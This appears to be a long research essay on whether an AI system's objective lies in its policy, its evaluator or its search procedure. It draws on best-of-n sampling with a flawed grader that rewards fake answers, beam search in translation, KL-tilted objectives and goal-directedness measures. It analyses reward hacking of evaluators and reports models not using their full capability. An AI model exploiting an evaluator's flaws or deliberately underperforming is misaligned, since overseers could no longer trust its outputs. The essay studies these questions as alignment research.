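Turner's warning against treating generator and grader as interchangeable parts doesn't carry over easily to best-of-n, where engineers can attach any evaluator to any policy. In the three-answer example, the policy receives no information about the evaluator, and the selection step compares n numbers without any planning. Neither searches for fakes, but at n = 1000 the system nearly always returns one.

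A policy that had learned this evaluator's weakness might write the fake 99 times in 100. With a single draw, one system returns a fake 1% of the time and the other 99%. With a thousand draws, both return a fake more than 99.99% of the time, so anyone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell which policy the system used.

Turner raised the same objection to a design that resembles best-of-n more closely than his actor and grader do. A program searches through every possible plan and picks the one that a fixed formula scores highest. Because the search covers every plan, it finds those that the formula overrates, even if no part of the program is motivated to get a high score. Best-of-n is a weaker version of this search, limited to what the policy writes.

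That limit resembles the reason Turner gives for not worrying much about his own choices. If he is picking one of three research projects and is in a bad mood when he considers the second, he may choose wrongly, but the errors in such a short list are usually small. He notes that selection for errors gets stronger as the list grows. A policy that writes fakes rarely enough for one search budget may therefore write them far too often for a larger one. In the example, keeping fakes below 5% of what the system returns would require a policy that writes them less than about once in 20,000 draws at n = 1000, and less than about once in 20 million at n = 1,000,000.

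People who reflect on their choices have a further protection, because they also decide how long to search and what to leave unexamined. In best-of-n, the engineers choose n, and the policy supplies the candidates but can't end the search or reject the highest-scoring candidate. When Turner describes values as steering a search, he is describing an agent with much more control over it than a frozen policy has.

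### Can the whole be a grader-optimizer when no part is?

Shah remarked in passing that a company can be trying to make money even if most of the people in it aren't. If so, a composite system could have an aim that none of its parts has. Best-of-n, for example, could be a grader-optimizer even though neither the policy nor the selection step is one.

Whether best-of-n is a grader-optimizer depends on which of Turner's descriptions one uses. Turner tentatively defines a grader-optimizer as a system that decides mainly by the outputs of an evaluating component and is oriented towards making those outputs as high as possible. Best-of-n fits this definition well. But Turner also requires that the prospect of a high evaluation motivate the planning, and nothing in best-of-n represents that prospect before the candidates are scored.

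Plain best-of-n resembles a grader-optimizer in what it selects but not in how it responds to obstacles. If engineers corrected the fake's score, a motivated grader-optimizer would search the new evaluator for another flaw. The policy in best-of-n would keep writing the same three answers in the same proportions, so the system would exploit another flaw only if one of those answers happened to do so. A company behaves more like the motivated agent, because its managers look for a new source of profit when they lose an old one.

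Other composite systems come closer. AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier high-scoring programs, so its later proposals depend on earlier scores. A loop like this can approach a flaw in the evaluator in small steps, even if no single rewrite is an attempt to exploit it.

### Does a policy that only samples have an objective?

Suppose a photographer takes a hundred portraits of someone who blinks in one of them, and an editor who likes closed eyes prints that one. The sitter didn't want to blink, but the sitter's wishes don't explain which picture was printed, and anyone predicting next month's picture should ask about the editor. Similarly, the policy view can be right that the policy is disposed towards honest attempts and still describe the thousand-draw system poorly. It describes the whole system well only when there is little selection, and perfectly when there is a single draw (n =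 1).

The comparison also gives the policy too much credit, because a sitter has wishes that don't depend on the photographs. The example specifies only three probabilities for the policy. They don't show that the fake is a lapse, and weak answers are even slightly more common than sound ones. A defender of the policy view who calls the weak answers failed attempts at sound ones needs a further fact about how the policy produces them.

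On Turner's account, values are influences on decisions and need no overall ranking, so a policy could have values without ever comparing two finished answers. But a broad reading of this account would count too many influences as values. A language model's weights also make grammatical sentences, polite openings and common phrases more likely. If each of these influences is a value, the policy has thousands of values, and it is hard to see why honesty in particular would be its objective.

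His detailed story about value-child suggests a narrower standard. On the boy's first day with his new values, his friends start talking about a video game. The boy predicts that he will daydream in math class, recognizes the conversation as the cause, and gets away by asking another boy about the homework. Working hard counts as a value here because predicting that he will work less hard changes what he does next.

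A policy could meet this standard within a single draw. One language model might detect a gap in its proof while reasoning and go back to repair it. Another might write an equally good proof by following a learned pattern, without checking anything. The two models could give each answer with the same probability on every request anyone has tried, and differ only on requests where the learned pattern fails. If the policy in the three-answer example is like the second model, it tends to write certain answers, but only the evaluator responds to the difference between a weak answer and a sound one.

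## The case for the search procedure: an objective that includes how the search is done

In machine translation, a single network often serves as both policy and evaluator. It assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and engineers use that probability as the translation's score. If two systems share such a network and still translate differently, the difference must come from the search procedure. This makes translation a good place to look for evidence that a system's objective includes how it searches.

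### When perfect search returns nothing

A translation network predicts one word at a time. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, including a symbol that ends the sentence. No system can score every possible translation, so most use beam search. At each step, beam search extends its partial translations by every possible next word and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 1 this is greedy search, which takes the most probable next word each time.

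Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often beam search misses the most probable translation. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their exact search can drop a partial translation, and everything that begins with it, once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. This method is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, but it is too slow for practical use. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

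| Search | BLEU | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the network gave the empty string its highest score. Each word in a real translation lowers the translation's probability, whereas the empty string needs only the end symbol. The empty string scored highest most often for long sentences, including nearly all of those above 40 tokens. Three other networks, including a larger and better one, gave it the top score for 26% to 48% of sentences.

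Later work found the same problem in general-purpose language models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, then the largest kind of model anyone had searched this way. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the same model trained further to follow instructions. These models are small by current standards, and the figures don't show how often a frontier model's most probable response is empty.

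### Search errors and model errors

Stahlberg and Byrne distinguish search errors, where the search misses the output that the scoring function ranks highest, from model errors, where the highest-ranked output is itself bad. In their experiment the two often cancelled out, because a search that missed the empty string usually returned a decent translation. They concluded that such systems need just the right amount of search error to work, which they found highly unsatisfactory.

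Both terms rest on the assumption that the network's score is the objective. An accurate, fluent translation counts as a search error if the network scored the empty string higher. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) similarly classes greedy search as an approximate method for finding the most likely text. Anyone who thinks beam search has a different objective has no reason to call its good translations errors.

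Whether ranking an empty translation first is a model error depends on the network's task. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a network with perfectly accurate probabilities can rank a bad output first. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but noise has replaced a fraction ε of the training examples with one of 10 bad outputs. Such a network still ranks a good translation first if ε is below one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, each extremely improbable. A bad output then ranks first unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, even if sampling would almost never produce one.

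Ranking the empty string highest is therefore a mistake if the network is meant to rank translations by quality, as an evaluator does, but it may be correct if the network is meant to reproduce how often each text occurs, as a policy does. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explicitly adopts the evaluator's standard, since its ideal network always gives the better of two translations the higher probability.

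Yan and colleagues also found that the top-scoring output can change greatly while the system's ordinary behavior stays much the same. Their standard English–German network scored an empty translation highest for 64.7% of sentences. Adding machine-made translations of the training sentences to the training data cut this to 0.9%, but raised the BLEU score under ordinary search only from 27.2 to 28.1. If the objective is whatever output the network scores highest, the first system's objective was usually an empty translation and the second's almost never was, even though a user would hardly have noticed a difference between the two systems.

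In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, beam search with k = 10 missed the most probable translation more than half the time and never returned an empty one. Failures this regular suggest the search favors some property of the text besides its probability. According to the evaluator view, the first system was trying to produce the most probable text, and weak search luckily kept it from succeeding. That account is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the failures were so regular.

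### Beam search as exact search for something else

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for that property. They asked which objective beam search would have to be pursuing for its outputs to be exactly right, and considered objectives of the form

log p(y) − c·R(y)

where p(y) is the network's probability for translation y, R(y) is a penalty and c is the penalty's strength. With c = 0, the best translation is the most probable one.

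Their penalties use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. An expected word has low surprisal and an unexpected one has high surprisal. For greedy search, the penalty is

R(y) = Σₜ (surprisal of the word chosen at step t − lowest surprisal available at step t)²

Suppose the network gives the end symbol a probability of 0.1 at the first step and some word a probability of 0.9. After that word, the sentence takes ten more steps, including the end symbol, and the most likely choice at each has a probability of 0.7. The full sentence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.025, so exact search would choose the empty string over it. Greedy search picks the word and finishes the sentence. The empty string's log-probability is 1.37 higher, but its penalty is (ln 9)², or 4.83, while the greedy sentence has no penalty. Once c exceeds 0.28, the penalized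 objective also ranks the sentence above the empty string.

Meister and colleagues prove that as c goes to infinity, greedy search finds exactly the best translation under this objective. The greedy translation and the best translation begin with the same start symbol. If they agree up to some step, any word at the next step other than the least surprising one adds a positive amount to the penalty, and multiplying that amount by c makes it grow without limit. The best translation must therefore use the word that greedy search picks, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

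The theorem for beam search applies to sets of k translations rather than single ones. At each step, the penalty compares the total surprisal of the k partial translations in the set with the lowest total that any k of the available candidates could have. As c goes to infinity, beam search with width k finds exactly the best set, and the system can then return the most probable translation in that set.

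The penalty lowers the score of a translation that makes later steps easier by including one very surprising step, which is how the empty string wins. Meister and colleagues connected this to the uniform information density hypothesis, that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", "that" is optional. Including it signals the start of a clause before the clause's content, so that no single word has to convey both.

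They then tested whether more even surprisal improves translations without beam search, by running exact search on the penalized objective. As they raised c, quality rose from the poor level of plain exact search to nearly that of the best beam search, and the settings with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. They also widened the beam on an English–French task. Plain beam search's score fell from 36.4 BLEU at k = 5 to 14.7 at k = 500, but with penalties for uneven or high surprisal, the score stayed at about 36.

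These results support the general idea better than they support evenness itself. Two of the penalties, the variance of surprisal and the differences in surprisal between neighboring words, measured only evenness. They did worst, probably because a text made entirely of unlikely words can also be very even. A penalty that added up the squares of all the surprisals did better.

Length could also explain much of what beam search contributes. Stahlberg and Byrne constrained exact search to translations of the same length as beam search's, and both methods then scored 37.0 BLEU on the 48% of sentences for which the computation finished in time. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent, provided the length was sufficient. Beam search's objective might therefore be evenly spread information or the most probable translation of a sensible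 length, and these experiments don't show which.

### Best-of-n and the price of an unlikely output

Best-of-n can also be described as optimizing an objective that includes more than the score. The description uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a system that returns output y with probability q(y), built on a policy that writes it with probability π(y), it is

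KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y)/π(y) )

This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the system returns an output and how often the policy writes it, averaged over the system's outputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the three-answer example, a system that always returned the sound answer would have a divergence of ln(1/0.49), or 0.71. One that always returned the fake would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61, because the policy writes the fake only 1% of the time.

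Khalaf and colleagues start from an objective that rewards high scores and penalizes divergence:

expected score − (1/λ) × KL(q‖π)

The best q is a tilted distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to π(y) × exp(λ × score). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by showing that, for any q, the objective equals a constant minus 1/λ times the divergence of q from the tilted distribution. The objective is therefore highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only if q is the tilted distribution.

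In the example, the tilted distribution changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Weak | Sound | Fake | Mean intended quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.542 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.894 | 0.061 | 0.729 |
| 19.5 | about 0 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.398 |
| 30 | about 0 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.087 |

Quality rises and falls much as it does under best-of-n, with a hacking threshold near λ = 6. The policy produces 49 sound answers for every fake, but the fake scores 0.2 higher. Fakes outnumber sound answers once exp(0.2λ) exceeds 49, which happens above λ = 5 ln 49, or about 19.5. λ therefore determines how much extra score from the evaluator makes up for a lower probability under the policy.

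In best-of-n, n has a similar role, but the match is only approximate. At n = 69, best-of-n also returns sound and fake answers about equally often. At n = 6, no single value of λ reproduces its output, because matching the ratio of sound to weak answers requires a λ of about 8.2, and matching the ratio of fake to sound answers requires about 5.7.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived an objective that fits best-of-n more closely:

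(n − 1) × expected value of ln F(y) − KL(q‖π)

Here F(y) is the chance that a fresh draw from the policy scores lower than y. The exchange rate is now n − 1, and the logarithm of the output's percentile replaces the score. If every single output has negligible probability, as is typical of long texts, the fit is essentially exact, because the best-of-n density at percentile u, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is proportional to exp((n − 1) ln u). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the converse for continuous scores, that best-of-n matches a tilted distribution exactly only if the raw scores behave like log-percentiles, up to a shift and a change of scale.

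The guarantees are weaker for ordinary scores. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the gap between the best-of-n and tilted distributions becomes small relative to output length when outputs are very long and n grows exponentially with their length. Their proof assumes that tokens are independent, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to texts in which tokens depend on earlier ones. For short outputs the gap can be large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs in which best-of-n has a noticeably worse trade-off between score and divergence than the tilted distribution until n is around 50.

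Amini and colleagues' objective is hard to reconcile with the view that the objective lies in the evaluator alone, because F depends on the policy. In the example, the sound answer outscores half of all draws. If retraining the policy made weak answers only 5% of draws, the sound answer would outscore only 5% of them, even though its score was still 0.8. Best-of-n would then maximize a different quantity, although the evaluator had not changed.

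### Is a changed exchange rate a changed goal?

Suppose one system always returns the sound answer and another always returns the fake. Under the KL objective, the first system's value is 0.8 − 0.71/λ and the second's is 1 − 4.61/λ. At λ = 6 the values are 0.68 and 0.23, so the sound system ranks higher. At λ = 30 they are 0.78 and 0.85, so the fake one does. If two people ranked the same pair of options in opposite orders, we would normally say that they wanted different things. By that standard, a larger λ is a different goal, and so is a larger n if n sets the trade-off between the evaluator's score and KL divergence.

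But people also make different choices when only their circumstances change. Someone who buys more fruit after the price falls needn't have come to like it more. Yang and colleagues formulate the problem in a way that fits this reading, maximizing the expected score alone subject to a limit on the divergence. As the limit rises, the solutions move through the same family of tilted distributions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar note that the divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n. This gives a limit of 1.8 at n = 6, too low for the system to always return fakes, and 6.9 at n = 1000, which is more than enough. On this reading, the system's objective is a high score throughout, and a larger budget lets it score higher.

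The two formulations have the same solutions, so we can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. We can instead compare how each search rule treats a rare, high-scoring output it has already found. If plain best-of-n draws one sound answer and one higher-scoring fake, it always returns the fake. It avoids unlikely outputs only because it seldom draws them. This supports treating the divergence as a limit on what the system can reach, and a high score as its goal.

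The softer rule only favors higher scores, so it can return a sound answer even when a fake scores higher. If it weights each draw by exp(λ × score) with λ = 6, and has one sound answer and one fake to choose from, it returns the sound one 23% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, with λ held fixed, the outputs approach the tilted distribution (the original distribution reweighted by exp(λ × score)) as the number of draws n grows, with a divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, the share of fakes therefore settles at about 6%, however many draws are made.

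Under the softer rule, increasing n makes the system better at pursuing the same objective, while increasing λ changes the objective. This objective differs from the evaluator's ranking, because the system regularly passes over the top-ranked draw. Engineers set the exchange rate in the selection step, not in the policy or the evaluator. This is the clearest case for placing part of the objective in the search procedure.

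Beam search resembles plain best-of-n here. As the beam widens, it approaches exact search, and the preference for even or well-sized translations disappears. If a restraint belongs to the objective only when it survives more computation, then ordinary beam search has probable text as its objective and is bad at finding it. By the same criterion, Meister and colleagues' penalized system, which still translates well at k = 500, does have evenness in its objective. This criterion seems reasonable, but it is optional. A translation system that always runs with k = 5 keeps its restraint whenever it is used, and someone describing that system may not care what it would do with a beam a hundred times wider.

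### Training a policy for the search that will use it

In the systems discussed so far, engineers add the search to a finished policy. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, instead train the policy for a particular search. They treat the search as a function that takes the policy's probabilities and a budget and returns the probabilities of the final output. Training adjusts the weights to improve that final output, even if individual samples from the policy get worse.

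Their simplest case is Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the search succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, their method multiplies the training signal from each problem by

N·p·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

With N = 100, this factor is 0.58 for a problem the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, and practically zero for one it solves half the time. A hundred attempts at the second problem are already almost certain to include a success, so training on it barely changes the policy.

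Ousherovitch and Tewari trained the language model Mistral-7B on competition mathematics in this way. With standard training, it solved 15.8% of problems in one attempt and 59.8% in 64 attempts. Training for N = 64 changed these figures to 13.5% and 67.6%. The drop in single-attempt accuracy is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, but single draws also got worse in one of two protein-design experiments with best-of-n. In the other, the policy trained for search was also much better at single draws, because standard training had settled on a mediocre type of protein.

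Where the objective includes how the search is done, judging the policy by itself is misleading. A tester who looked only at single answers from the Mistral model would conclude that the special training had made it slightly worse. The model spreads its attempts more widely, which makes sense only in a system that samples many answers. Turner warned against treating the generator and the grader as independent parts because the same history shapes both, and here that history includes the search and its budget.

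This weakens the claim that a policy has its own objective and that search is only added later. But it doesn't show that the objective lies in the search procedure now running. Engineers could take the policy trained for N = 64 and draw only one answer per prompt. Its weights would still reflect the 64-draw search, even though that search was no longer running.

The method can also move an evaluator's faults into the policy. For best-of-n, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply the training signal for an output by N × (the chance that a draw scores lower)ᴺ⁻¹. In the three-answer example with N = 100, this factor is about 37 for the fake and practically zero for the sound answer. Training on these scores would teach the policy to produce more fakes, even at n = 1, where the evaluator does not affect which answer is returned.

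### Does every procedure optimize something?

One objection to treating a search procedure as exact optimization is that any procedure can be treated this way. A faulty program that translates every sentence as "potato" perfectly minimizes a penalty that is zero for "potato" and one for every other output. If an objective is this easy to construct, the fact that a system optimizes one is no evidence of what its goals are.

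Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show that the approach covers many methods even with quite natural objectives. They describe choosing the next word as picking the probability distribution that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty. Using no penalty gives greedy search, penalizing predictability gives ordinary random sampling, and adding constraints gives several other common methods. Even a single draw from a policy, with no search, optimizes an objective, which is to diverge as little as possible from that policy. Ji and colleagues use the framework to design new sampling methods, but because so many procedures fit it, fitting it is weak evidence that a procedure has a goal.

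Meister and colleagues' theorem for greedy search is open to this objection. Their penalty compares each word with the word greedy search would choose, so apart from ties only the greedy translation has a penalty of zero. As c goes to infinity, the network's probability for the whole translation no longer affects the result. Taken alone, the theorem is close to the tautology that greedy search returns its own output.

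The work that followed the theorem keeps the idea from being trivial. The squared-surprisal penalty doesn't refer to beam search, so beam search could have scored badly on it. The penalty also led to predictions about other procedures, which Meister and colleagues confirmed when the penalties kept wide beams from failing and the penalized objective made exact search useful. The "potato" objective yields no predictions about any other program. Still, similar BLEU scores don't prove that two systems have the same objective, and a preference for the right length might have passed some of the same tests.

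Best-of-n can pass a similar test. Amini and colleagues trained a language model on the objective they had derived, so that a single draw would imitate best-of-n. On a task of writing positive film reviews, this model came closer to best-of-n's performance than models trained by the standard methods did. A quite different procedure can therefore also optimize the objective. Best-of-n can also fail at the KL objective with raw scores, as it does when n is small.

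The search procedure contributes less in best-of-n, however, than in translation. Beam search's hidden preference explained why a network that ranked an empty output first produced good sentences, which nobody could have predicted from the network's scores. For best-of-n, the derived objective adds only the exchange rate n − 1 to the evaluator's ranking and the policy's probabilities. Anyone who has those three things can use the formula Aⁿ − Bⁿ to calculate how often the system will return each answer, without attributing any objective to the search.

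## Reading the objective from behaviour

Even a program that prints "potato" maximizes some function, so a behavioural account needs a standard for deciding which, if any, of the functions a system maximizes is its objective. Most formal work on the problem takes its standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

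### The intentional stance

In what Dennett called the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. The intentional stance is often the only practical one. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits, but any chess player can guess that it will take an undefended queen.

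Dennett held that a system this method predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, place him in a tradition called interpretationism, which requires no particular structure inside the system. They report that Dennett counts an attribution only if it explains the system better than a description of it as a physical object or an artifact does. This is his answer to the objection that the view grants beliefs too freely, perhaps even to thermometers. The potato program doesn't meet Dennett's condition, because the description "it prints 'potato'" is already enough to predict everything it does.

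Engineers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour instead of finding behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given function. Early methods assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally. Later "maximum entropy" methods assume only that it chooses better options more often, so a few bad choices don't rule out a hypothesis about its goal.

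Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each changes no choices (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). Other ambiguities disappear if the agent is optimal and the observer can watch it in enough different environments.

A best-of-n system's ranking is much easier to learn when the observer can see the rejected candidates. In the three-answer example with n = 6, about 5.7% of requests produce at least one sound answer and at least one fake. An observer with the full logs needs only one such request to learn that the system ranks fakes higher, while one who sees only the returned answers has to infer the ranking from how often each kind appears.

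### Goals as short descriptions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by stating which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating what it tries to achieve. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule, with even prior odds, then gives the probability that the system is an agent. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a longer description must predict the behaviour better to end up equally probable.

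They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculated odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one in favour of the agent description.

Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description predicted this path much worse than the device description did. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with a penalty for each change, and the agent description did far better than the device description. Under this method, a system therefore counts as having changed its goal only if the change improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

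Two of their informal examples resemble parts of a composite system. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without any search. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this standard, a policy on its own can have an objective, even if it never compares two finished outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", and the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally short.

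Best-of-n seems closer to the thermostat. "Draw n outputs and return the one with the highest score" is as short as "get a high score", and it predicts more because it also gives the frequency of each answer. Both descriptions have to include the evaluator, which adds the same length to each. So even if the score does better on the compression test than other candidate goals, that doesn't show that the system has a goal.

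### How well does a utility function predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a posited utility function helps to predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision with k options, they model an agent with utility function U as choosing option d with probability

π_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′)), where the sum covers all k options.

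The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option ever more reliably. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(d) − ln(1/k) ],

where the average is over the system's actual choices. Letting β vary means that a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best-fitting rationality parameter β is ln 2, which makes the model go towards the cheese 80% of the time as well. The model's average log-probability for the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference,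 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

β can also be negative, in which case the agent favours the worst options. A system that reliably avoids something therefore gets as high a MEG as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative sign instead.

### The verdict depends on the budget

We can apply the same measure to the three-answer example. The options are weak, sound and fake, and the two candidate utility functions are intended quality (0.3, 0.8, 0) and score (0.3, 0.8, 1.0). The last column gives the MEG for a utility function fitted separately to the frequencies at each budget.

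| n | MEG for intended quality | MEG for score | MEG for a newly fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.73 (β = 4.9) | 0.07 (β = 1.4) | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.03 (β = −0.7) | 0.40 (β = 4.7) | 0.44 |
| 1000 | 1.10 (β about −30) | 1.10 (β about 50) | 1.10 |

A tester with data only from n = 6 would conclude that the system pursues good answers, while one with data only from n = 100 would conclude that it pursues the score. At n = 1000, intended quality and the score both predict the system's behaviour almost perfectly, but intended quality does so only if the system is assumed to avoid it. Treating intended quality as the goal at all three budgets would therefore require explaining why extra computation makes the system start avoiding good answers. If the score is the goal, β rises with the budget, as a measure of competence should.

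The score explains the behaviour poorly at n = 6 because the model treats all three answers as equally available. An agent with a mild preference for high scores would then return fakes more often than sound answers, but the real system seldom has a fake to return. If the model and the baseline both use the policy's own probabilities instead, the score achieves 0.63 out of a possible 0.64 at n = 6, compared with 0.37 for intended quality. At n = 100, the score achieves nearly all of the possible 2.52. The evaluator's ranking therefore explains the behaviour well at every budget only when the observer also knows what the policy tends to propose.

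Comparing the system with an ideal search supports the same conclusion. A search that maximized intended quality would match the system whose evaluator scores fakes 0, and would return a sound answer with probability 1 − 0.51ⁿ. At n = 6 this probability is 0.982, compared with 0.926 for the actual system, and a tester could easily attribute the gap to occasional mistakes. At n = 100 the ideal search almost never fails, but the actual system returns a sound answer with probability only 0.366.

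The newly fitted utility does best in every row because it can match any set of frequencies. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, any policy with fixed outputs looks perfectly directed at producing them, so we learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

### Is economy a reason to believe?

The hypothesis that the system's goal changes with the budget n requires a new utility function for every n. For three answers, that means two new numbers each time, since only differences in utility matter. The evaluator hypothesis uses the same ranking for every n, and its competence parameter is n itself, which doesn't have to be fitted because the engineers set it.

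The evaluator hypothesis is clearly better than its rival for predicting how the system will behave at an untried budget. Given the evaluator's ranking and the policy's probabilities, the formula Aⁿ − Bⁿ gives a forecast for every budget n, whereas a utility function fitted at n = 6 gives none for n = 100.

But the hypothesis that the system wants good answers at every budget and mistakenly believes that fakes are excellent also needs only one goal. It predicts the same outputs as "the system wants high scores", because in both cases the system returns whatever the evaluator ranks highest, and it is hardly any longer to state. So simplicity counts against positing a new goal for every budget, but it doesn't help us choose between a goal of high scores and a goal of good answers pursued with a faulty estimate.

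The tie reflects how behavioural accounts define belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defined belief in terms of desire in a similar way. An observer can therefore attribute a different desire and still predict the same behaviour by adjusting the attributed belief.

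### Separating trying from succeeding

The same trade-off arises between goals and capabilities. A system that produces poor results may be incapable, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities in full:

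goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance)

A value of 1 means the model uses its full capability, even if the result is poor. A value of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the best performance a model was capable of by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a measuring tool whose readings were off by about 10%. It could measure each block as often as it liked and average the readings. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it thought tallest. The difference between these towers and the ones the model built showed how much of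 its ability it left unused.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. No model performed perfectly in a task that required both planning and building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still came close to full goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

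This separation depends on models trying harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model also held back when estimating a single height, its measured capability would be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that a model may be pursuing other goals at the same time, such as brevity, which developers often train for. A model might therefore stop measuring early because it is trying hard to be brief.

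In the three-answer example, the goal-directedness score depends on what counts as a capability. With performance measured by intended quality, the system scores about 0 at n = 1000, while picking one of the three answers at random would score 0.37. If the system could have stopped after six draws, it could have scored 0.745, so its goal-directedness is about −0.97, strongly against good answers. If it must return the highest-scoring of its thousand draws, its actual performance is also the best it can do. The formula then gives exactly 1, which would mean that the system is trying as hard as it can to give good answers and failing because it lacks the ability. Those who say the goal has changed and those who say only the success has changed could each use this measure, with different assumptions about what the system could have done.

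### Any goal can fit

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result about such trade-offs. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour meets this condition.

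A natural response is to prefer the simplest combination. They show that this doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are very simple:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it actually takes, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants the exact opposite of what it seems to want, and its planner always picks the worst action by that standard.

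The first two types take little more to describe than the behaviour itself, while a sensible account of a human being, with realistic desires and biases, should take longer to describe. The third type can be built from any sensible account by reversing two signs, so it is about as simple as the account it reverses. The negative values of β in the MEG table are reversals of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent wants or how it reasons, and that these can't be derived from behaviour alone. More observations don't help, because their proofs assume that the observer already knows the agent's behaviour in every situation.

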